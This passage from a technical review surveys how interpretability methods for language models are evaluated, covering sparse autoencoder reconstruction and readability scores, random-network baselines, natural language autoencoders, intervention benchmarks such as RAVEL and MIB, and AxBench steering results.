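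The score is so high mainly because zeroing the activations can erase nearly everything the network has computed up to that layer. If the researchers used the average activation as the baseline instead and the loss rose only to 7, the same SAE would recover 1 − 0.5/5 = 90%.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq also objects to the linear scale. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the lower a model's loss already is, the more training each further reduction takes. Bushnaq suggests converting the loss into training compute. Scaling curves show how loss falls within a family of models as training compute increases, so they can be used to find how much compute would produce a model as good as the one with the SAE inserted. In a family where ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.25, the increase of 0.5 in the example corresponds to a factor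 of 100. The network with the SAE would perform like a model trained with 1% of the original model's compute, despite recovering 95% of the loss.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives both figures for an SAE with 16 million latents trained on activations from GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq knew of no better result and guessed that most SAEs would score between 1% and 10% on this compute measure, or lower. These figures are for an SAE at a single layer. Tracing a computation through the network requires SAEs at several layers, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

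The conversion is hard in practice. One person who replied to Bushnaq points out that the right scaling curve for a model is usually difficult to find, and reports the plain increase in loss instead. Another agrees that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers. Readers can calculate whichever score they prefer if a paper gives all three losses, but Bushnaq complains that papers often leave some out.

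### Good reconstruction without the right features

A reconstruction score means little without the SAE's width and L0. Gao and colleagues call an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent "completely structure-less and uninteresting", yet it can reconstruct activations very well. A two-dimensional example shows how. If 360 latents are placed in a plane, one for each degree of the circle, every activation lies within half a degree of some latent, and that latent alone can reconstruct it with a squared error below 0.01% of its squared length. This is true whatever the activations represent. In hundreds of dimensions, this precision would require an impossible number of latents, but a wider SAE still has more directions to choose from and reaches a low error more easily. For this reason, Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare the errors of SAEs of different widths. At the other extreme,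 an SAE that copies each number in the activation reconstructs it perfectly, but its description is no sparser than the original.

Even at a fixed width, the pressure towards sparsity can favour a worse description. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2025) describes one such failure, feature absorption, which can arise when one feature implies another. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as the direction (0, 1). Leaving out the directions for other words, the activation for "snake" is (1, 0), and the activation for "short" is (1, 1) because "short" also starts with S.

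An SAE with one latent for each of these directions needs both latents for "short", each with a value of 1. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the values, or 2. Another SAE could keep the "starts with S" latent but turn the "short" latent to point along (0.71, 0.71). That latent can reconstruct (1, 1) alone, with a value of 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct both words perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty and fewer active latents on "short". This requires its "starts with S" latent to be inactive on "short". Encoder weights of (1, −1) achieve this, since they give 1 for "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short".

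The second SAE therefore has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S but misses "short". Explained variance is the same with or without absorption, and L0 is better with it, so a researcher can't discover the exception from either score. Absorption could also make a latent that seems to detect dishonest statements inactive on one common kind of dishonest statement.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measures the gap between reconstruction and recovery on artificial data. Each activation has 100 numbers and is the sum of, on average, 20 directions chosen at random from a set of 3,200. The paper tests four types of SAE, all with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. TopK keeps the k largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some can use more latents than others. JumpReLU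 learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested groups of latents, and the smaller groups must also reconstruct the activations by themselves.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost nothing. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

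The second test was more realistic, with some features up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. Leaving out a feature that appears in three out of a million activations barely raises an SAE's average error. Missing rare features matters for safety because the behaviour researchers are looking for may be rare.

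These features occurred independently, unlike those in real networks. The same paper also tested the four types on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated.

| SAE type (L0 setting of 20) | Explained variance | Average similarity of true features to the nearest latent |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

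Here the SAEs rank in the same order in both columns, so explained variance did help to choose between SAEs with the same width and sparsity. But it was a poor guide to how good any of them was. An SAE with an explained variance of 0.80 had an average similarity of only 0.32, which means that most true features had no close match.

### Automated interpretability

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models. One model receives texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A second model receives the description and some new texts, and predicts where the latent is active. The accuracy of these predictions is the readability score.

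The second model's task depends on the scoring method. In simulation scoring, it predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection scoring, it decides whether each text activates the latent. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether those are the tokens where the latent was active. Detection and fuzzing take much less compute than simulation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used detection with 100 texts per latent, 50 that activated it and 50 random texts that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

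Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" has perfect recall because it covers every case in which the unit is active, but poor precision because it also covers "bus stop" and "stop the car". According to EleutherAI, a research group that develops these methods, simulation scoring is biased towards recall, and a model that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. Detection has the same weakness when the inactive texts are random, because few of them will contain "stop". The description could then score close to 100% even if only one "stop" in ten followed "don't" or "can't". Absorption can escape notice in the same way, since "words starting with S" would look like an excellent description unless the test included "short".

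Harder test texts would help, for example ones that fit the description but do not activate the latent. Gao and colleagues used less compute by replacing English descriptions with patterns of tokens. Their program takes a text that activates the latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which tokens in that ending are replaceable. Precision and recall are then easy to measure separately. The pattern for one latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and the pattern for another had 0.06 and 0.05. The second latent may have an abstract meaning that no pattern of tokens can express. The method also scores latents too highly if they are active on almost everything, because they are trivial to describe. An SAE with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active at once, did well for this reason.

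### Scoring without descriptions

A latent may score poorly because it has no clear meaning, because the first model described it badly, or because the second model misapplied a good description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*, also from EleutherAI, removes the description step. It adapts existing tests to score the latent directly from texts, and compares the results with human judgements.

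In one test from research on image networks, people see two images, only one of which strongly activates a certain unit, and have to say which one. The unit counts as interpretable if people usually answer correctly and agree with one another. Intruder detection is a version for text. A person or a language model reads, for example, four texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. A latent that responds to both Korean text and academic citations would score poorly because the texts that activate it have little in common.

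Scoring a latent without a description leaves fewer sources of error. But it produces only a number, so a researcher who wants to know what the latent responds to still needs a description. The choice of the odd text matters as much as the choice of inactive texts does in detection. Most people could pick out a random text placed among four that contain "don't stop", but far fewer could pick out one about a bus stop.

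### Descriptions of individual neurons

Readability scores also apply to a network's own neurons. Researchers largely turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to have too many unrelated meanings. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire of its own methods, disputes this. It reports that most neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single computational role or one role that matters far more than the rest, though it acknowledges that some are polysemantic.

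AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways. A judge model that read the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A model could also use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Finally, the researchers removed the neuron, which made the network worse, and then put back values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

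The 95% comes from the easy version of the detection test, which uses random text for comparison, so it doesn't rule out overly broad descriptions. The 73% is stronger evidence because the predicted values had to be good enough for the rest of the network to use, but it applies only when the neuron is strongly active.

Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in each run of the network, the loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, the increase would be about 0.06, far less than the 0.5 in the SAE example above. Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the network, so there is no reconstruction to check for faithfulness.

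### SAEs trained on random networks

If a readability score measures what a network has learned, it should be much lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on each normal model and on several randomised versions of it. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept only the learned vectors that represent each token at the input and output. A third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, which removed even the identity of the tokens.

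Llama-3.1-70B described 100 latents from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, and only the control was close to chance. Explained variance was also similar in many settings. The gap between trained and randomised versions was clearer in the smallest models, which agrees with earlier work on a one-layer network.

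The likely explanation is that random weights still turn each token into a distinctive list of numbers. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active on one particular word, and a description such as "the word Paris" is easy to write and to apply. To check this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the randomised models. So the trained networks contained something that the randomised ones lacked, but the standard scores did not reflect it.

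In the chess experiment, by contrast, the SAE latents scored far lower on the random network than on the trained one. That score used labels for piece positions, which a random network does not compute in any accessible form. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because a rare concept often has its own rare word, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. They also accept that a random network performs a simple kind of computation, which its SAE may describe correctly. On that view, the readability score is accurate, but treating it as evidence of learning is a mistake.

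### SAEs with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* leaves the network intact and randomises parts of the SAE, using baselines that limit what training can change. The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder's random directions stay fixed during training. In the soft-frozen version, training can adjust each direction, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8. The frozen-encoder baseline fixes the random weights that help determine when each latent is active, and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

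In the paper's main comparison, the baselines scored 0.79 in explained variance, against 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 in readability, 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 in causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing latent values alters one fact in the model's answers without disturbing others. No single baseline achieved all four baseline scores. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 show how the baselines differ.

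| SAE | What training can change | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Encoder, and decoder within limits | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Thresholds and decoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which was much worse than the trained SAE at reconstruction and editing. The other three figures come from the soft-frozen decoder.

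Each baseline still trains much of the SAE. Readability depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn sensible latents, such as one active on expressions of kindness, even though each latent's decoder direction is partly or wholly random. Only the baseline with a frozen encoder tests random activity, and its latents were less readable. About 30% of them scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. This suggests that the readability score responds to learning in the encoder.

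The soft-frozen decoder can also move further from its starting point than its similarity limit of 0.8 suggests. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given feature, but training could raise that to about 0.6. The paper calculates that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, which rules out a close match but not a partial one.

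Tighter limits partly address this objection. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, the perpendicular component can be at most 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, but probing remained at 0.64 and editing at 0.68. Evidently, directions need not match the network's features closely to achieve these two scores. The paper argues that with so many latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

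Another possible defence of SAEs is that they represent features in groups of latents, which tests of single latents miss. When probes could use five latents, the trained BatchTopK SAE reached 0.85 and the best frozen one 0.80. Across the study's two models and three layers, the corresponding gaps ranged from 3% to 8%, which the paper considers too small to support this defence. It adds that researchers label and edit latents one at a time, so a defence based on groups would undermine the usual reason for using an SAE.

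With three random seeds each, the trained SAEs still beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. Some of the ties in editing mean little. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5.

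The paper presents these results as a criticism of the metrics, and they do not show that SAEs learn nothing. It recommends training the same three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each metric. For example, a readability score of 0.90 is easier to interpret when readers know that a mostly random decoder scores 0.87.

The paper also offers a reason why reconstruction is such weak evidence about the directions. After 5% of the training steps for one JumpReLU SAE, most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found a similar pattern in SAEs trained from different random seeds with limited compute. Their reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity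 between their directions was within 1.5% of that expected from random directions.

### Text trained for reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders combine the two kinds of score by reconstructing an activation from a written description of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone.

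Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude writes of the text leading up to each activation, after which they explain 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, which raises explained variance to 60–80%. The reconstruction error does not reward descriptions for being true or even legible. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while explained variance continued to rise.

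With the summaries, the descriptions stayed readable, although the writing got worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so reconstruction depended mostly on the text's ordinary meaning. During training, the descriptions also became more informative on questions with known answers, though accuracy on one classification test rose only from 83% to 86%.

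Many of the claims in the descriptions were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a specific source that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

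*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how independent the two properties can be. It used Anthropic's code to train two autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Claude then checked the claims in the resulting descriptions against the original texts.

| Starting summaries | Explained variance before / after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims before / after (%) |
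|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 / 0.70 | 21 / 7.6 |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.7 |

The second autoencoder came to reconstruct activations almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning improved the first autoencoder's reconstruction but made its claims less accurate. Training did remove useless text. When researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, because it took up space and carried no information about the activation.

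One possible explanation is that most of the reconstruction accuracy comes from a small part of the description. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, explained 67% of the variance. False claims might also help reconstruction if they vary with the text in a consistent way that the reconstructor can learn.

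The experiment used a small model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic's version, and its descriptions were much less accurate than those for Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder explained 61% of the variance, less than either of the two on Qwen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming any conclusion with a separate method.

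## Tests that change the representation and watch the model

Probes can detect information that a network does not use, because they only observe its activations. To find out what the network uses, researchers change part of the representation while the network runs and watch the output. If one value affects the answer and another only correlates with that value, a probe can detect the concept equally well from either, but only changing the first value changes the answer. Amnesic probing was an early test of this kind.

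The result depends on what researchers put in place of the original value. Zeros or random noise can push the network into a state that no input produces, and that state may itself cause a wrong answer. A common alternative is the interchange intervention, or activation patching, in which researchers run the network on a second input and copy the value from that run into the run on the first input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument for this method in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods: the changed component only takes values that some input produces.

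The second input also determines what the test measures. One much-studied task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Swapping the two names in the second input tests how the network chooses between the two people, while replacing one of them with a random name tests only whether the network ranks the right name above a random one.

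### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues turn the results of such interventions into three scores. Let S be the part under test, such as a group of latents, and M the model's average performance on some behaviour. "Replaced" means set to reference values, for example those from another input.

necessity = 1 − M(S replaced) / M(original)

sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced) / M(original)

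specificity = |drop on the target behaviour| / sum of |drops| on the target and control behaviours

The drop on a behaviour is M(original) − M(S replaced).

Suppose a model answers French questions in French 90% of the time, and ten latents seem to be responsible. Replacing them lowers the rate to 18%, a drop of 0.72, so necessity is 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.80. Keeping them and replacing everything else gives a rate of 36%, so sufficiency is 0.36/0.90 = 0.40. If replacing the ten latents also lowers accuracy by 0.06 on arithmetic and 0.12 on history questions, specificity is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06 + 0.12) = 0.80.

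Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the necessity and sufficiency tests with the same number of random components. If replacing ten random latents lowered the figure from 90% to 63%, their necessity would be 0.30, and some of the 0.80 above would reflect general damage from replacing latents.

High scores on all three are rare. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit (a set of connected components that carries out a task) is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. Necessity is low when the network has a backup that takes over. Specificity depends on which control behaviours the researchers choose. It also does not measure the size of the effect, so latents that lower the target behaviour by only 0.01 score a perfect 1 if they lower nothing else.

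Guessing distorts the other two scores. On a yes-or-no task, a model that falls from 90% to 50% has lost the whole ability, but the necessity formula gives only 0.44. Mueller and colleagues avoid this when they score circuits by subtracting the performance of an empty circuit, in which they have replaced every component:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer over the alternative. Because a larger circuit usually scores higher, the reported result is the average distance of faithfulness from 1 across circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections. For GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John, this distance is 0.75 for random circuits and 0.02 or 0.03 for circuits found by the best methods.

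### Moving Paris to Japan

An intervention on a single concept should change that concept and leave related ones unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this requirement. It contains facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of 3,552 cities, it lists the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. An interpretability method has to find the part of the activation that holds one of these attributes.

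Karvonen and colleagues describe how the test works for an SAE, with the country of Paris as the target:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a city" and record the SAE's latent values at the word "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on a prompt that asks which country Paris is in, and encode the activation at the word "Paris".
3. Overwrite the values of the "country" latents with those from Tokyo. A trained mask of ones and zeros determines which latents these are.
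4. Decode the edited latents, put the result back into the model and let it finish. The intervention has worked if the model now answers "Japan".
5. Make the same edit in a prompt about the language that people in Paris speak. The model should still answer "French".

The cause score is the share of trials in which the target attribute changes to the new value. The isolation score is the share in which another attribute keeps its old value, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two:

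disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

If the country changes in 70% of trials and the other attributes stay the same in 90%, the score is the average, 80%. An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, as it would on the editing score where partly random SAEs matched fully trained ones.

Huang and colleagues tested eight approaches on Llama2-7B. They held out some of the entities in one experiment and some of the prompt wordings in another.

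| Method | Labels used in training | Score on new entities (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | None | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | Correct answers after a swap | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask over neurons, multi-task | Correct answers after a swap | 53.7 | 53.9 |
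| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Correct answers after a swap | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | Correct answers after a swap | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS learns a small set of directions by swapping the values along candidate directions, checking whether the model gives the answer the swap should produce, and adjusting the directions accordingly. The multi-task version also penalizes changes to other attributes, so its training objective closely matches the benchmark's score. Its lead is therefore unsurprising, although it held up on entities and prompts outside the training data. The SAE and the probe scored about the same as an edit that does nothing. Both the SAE and the principal components needed labels after training, because a classifier had to pick the features that represented each attribute.

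Country and language were among the hardest pairs of attributes to separate, as were latitude and longitude, and all five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs. This may not be a fault in the methods, because an intervention that makes the model place Paris in Japan could reasonably also change its answer about the language spoken there to Japanese. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable in the model, so a perfect score may be impossible. Separation also depended on depth. For the country directions that multi-task DAS found, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

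SAEs have since improved on RAVEL. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which overlapping latents compete to explain the activation. On Gemma-2-2B, this method outperformed all the other SAEs in the comparison, and it kept improving as the number of latents grew from about 16,000 to 524,000, while the others largely levelled off.

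Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few important latents can alter the model's answer even when the concept is spread over many, so a successful edit does not show that the chosen latents contain the whole concept. They consider setting latents to zero a stricter test, because the concept's influence disappears only if the researchers have found every latent that carries it. Their two new metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, both use this test.

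### Disentanglement in image models

Researchers were trying to separate concepts long before RAVEL. They trained autoencoders on pictures of simple scenes and tested whether each unit of the learned code captured one factor, such as an object's shape, colour or position. They knew the factors because they had generated the pictures.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three scores, now known as DCI. They train a predictor of each factor from the code and record how much each unit contributes. Disentanglement is high if each unit matters for only one factor, completeness is high if each factor depends on only one unit, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. The disentanglement of a unit i is

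Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ lists the unit's importance for each factor as shares that add up to 1. H is the entropy of those shares, scaled so that equal shares give 1. With two factors, a unit with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, and a unit with equal shares scores 0.

The mutual information gap, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), compares the two units that carry the most information about a factor:

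gap = (information in the best unit − information in the second-best unit) / entropy of the factor

If an object's position has an entropy of 2 bits, and the two best units carry 1.5 and 0.5 bits about it, the gap is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The final score is the average gap over all factors.

These metrics can contradict each other. Suppose one unit stores a different number for every combination of shape and colour, and the other units are constant. The mutual information gap is then a perfect 1 for both factors, because no other unit carries information about either. But if the unit is equally important for both factors, its DCI disentanglement is 0, so the gap is closer to a measure of completeness. Both metrics also share the main limitation of probes, because neither tests whether anything uses the information in the code.

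Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* why good scores are hard to achieve without labels. If two independent factors, a and b, follow the same bell curve, then the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. A method that uses only the data cannot determine which pair is the original. Their theorem shows that, for any two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing the distribution of the data. Learning the right factors therefore requires assumptions about the model and the data.

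Locatello et al. (2019) trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets and found that the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the choice of disentanglement method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

SAEs do assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions. They could still find the right features, but the theorem means that their success depends on how well this assumption fits the network. Huang and colleagues cite the theorem to explain why the unsupervised methods did so badly on RAVEL.

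### Finding a known variable

Mueller and colleagues extended the approach from stored facts to the steps of a calculation. They write down a simple algorithm for a task and test whether an interpretability method can find one of its variables in the network. For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry from the units to the tens, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If a method has located the carry in the model's activations, copying that part from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

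Other tasks use multiple-choice questions about school science or the colours of objects. Their variable is the position of the correct answer, which the algorithm works out before it looks up the letter. The benchmark also includes facts about cities from RAVEL and the sentences about Mary and John. The models were Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, though not every model was good enough at every task. The results for Llama are typical. Each cell gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

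| Method | Answer position, object colours (%) | Answer position, science (%) | Carry in addition (%) | Continent of a city (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| Mask over SAE latents | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
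| Swap the whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

As before, DAS did best and was the only method here that used the expected answers to build its directions. The comparison between SAE latents and neurons is fairer, because the same kind of trained mask selected from both. The SAE latents scored lower than the neurons on all four variables, so the SAE offered no advantage on these tasks.

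The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret. Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of success on Llama, and the results on Gemma were at chance. The carry is known to exist only in the researchers' algorithm. The models may add numbers without one, or they may represent it in a nonlinear form that none of these methods can isolate.

### Steering a model towards a concept

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a concept's direction to its activations while it writes, then check whether the concept appears in the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents for these models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it as training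 data for the supervised methods.

The benchmark tests detection and steering. In the detection part, methods have to recognise texts that contain a concept, and the test includes difficult cases where a related word appears in a different sense. In the steering part, the model follows ordinary instructions while the method steers it, and GPT-4o-mini rates each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

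| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 | – |

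Asking the model to include the concept steered it best. SAEs did worse than simply using the difference between average activations with and without the concept. A method could also detect a concept well and still steer poorly. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst at steering, and choosing an SAE latent that detected the concept better did not improve steering. The detection scores are weak evidence about the model, since counting words in the text gave almost the same result.

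The SAEs may have done poorly partly because of their labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatically written descriptions often focus on particular words and miss more abstract meanings. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling latents of Gemma-2-9B with the tags people had put on their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but still not as well as prompting.

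Jørgensen and Hansen asked a narrower question than Wu and colleagues, who started with a list of concepts and tested how well each method could produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept up to 50 of the best matches between latents and tags, so they measured how well an SAE can steer towards concepts it represents clearly. The prompting scores also rose with the new labels, which suggests the concepts were easier. Still, matching latents to tags by correlation alone worked almost as well as also testing the latents' effect on the output, so for these latents a good label also predicted that effect fairly well.

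Other work from 2026 has improved steering without SAEs. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a steering prompt changes the activations by running the same response with and without the prompt. The change was large at some words and almost zero at others, whereas most steering methods apply the same strength at every word. They trained a method that calculates a separate strength for each word, and report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, got better AxBench results by steering at only a few words of the prompt than by steering across the whole text. Prompting's large lead in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the limits of working with activations.

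AxBench scores are comparable only under the same test conditions. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scores 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B with shorter responses and different instructions, compared with about 0.64 in the original study. The paper's own method, a "shift adapter", scores 0.867, which is comparable with LoRA's 0.914 but not with scores from the original study. Steering strength also matters, because stronger steering made responses less relevant for every method Wu and colleagues tested. A deployed system cannot search for the best strength in each new situation, so *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) fixes one setting and checks control, the model's other abilities and performance under stress together.

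### Changes through an unused pathway

All these tests assume that if changing a direction changes the output in the expected way, the model normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) challenged this assumption in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by showing that an intervention can produce the expected output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

Consider a network that receives a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs

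y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three numbers in the activation. The output always equals x, and it gets there through h₃ alone. The value of h₁ follows the input but has no effect on the output. The value of h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

The inputs 2 and 6 give activations (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6). Copying h₃ from the second run into the first gives (2, 0, 6) and the expected output of 6. A researcher could instead swap the value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve h₃. The two activations have values of 2/√2 and 6/√2 along this direction. Raising the first to match the second adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (4, 2, 2). The output is 0 + 4 + 2 = 6, again the expected answer. But this swap used the information in h₁ to switch on h₂, and the real pathway through h₃ did not change.

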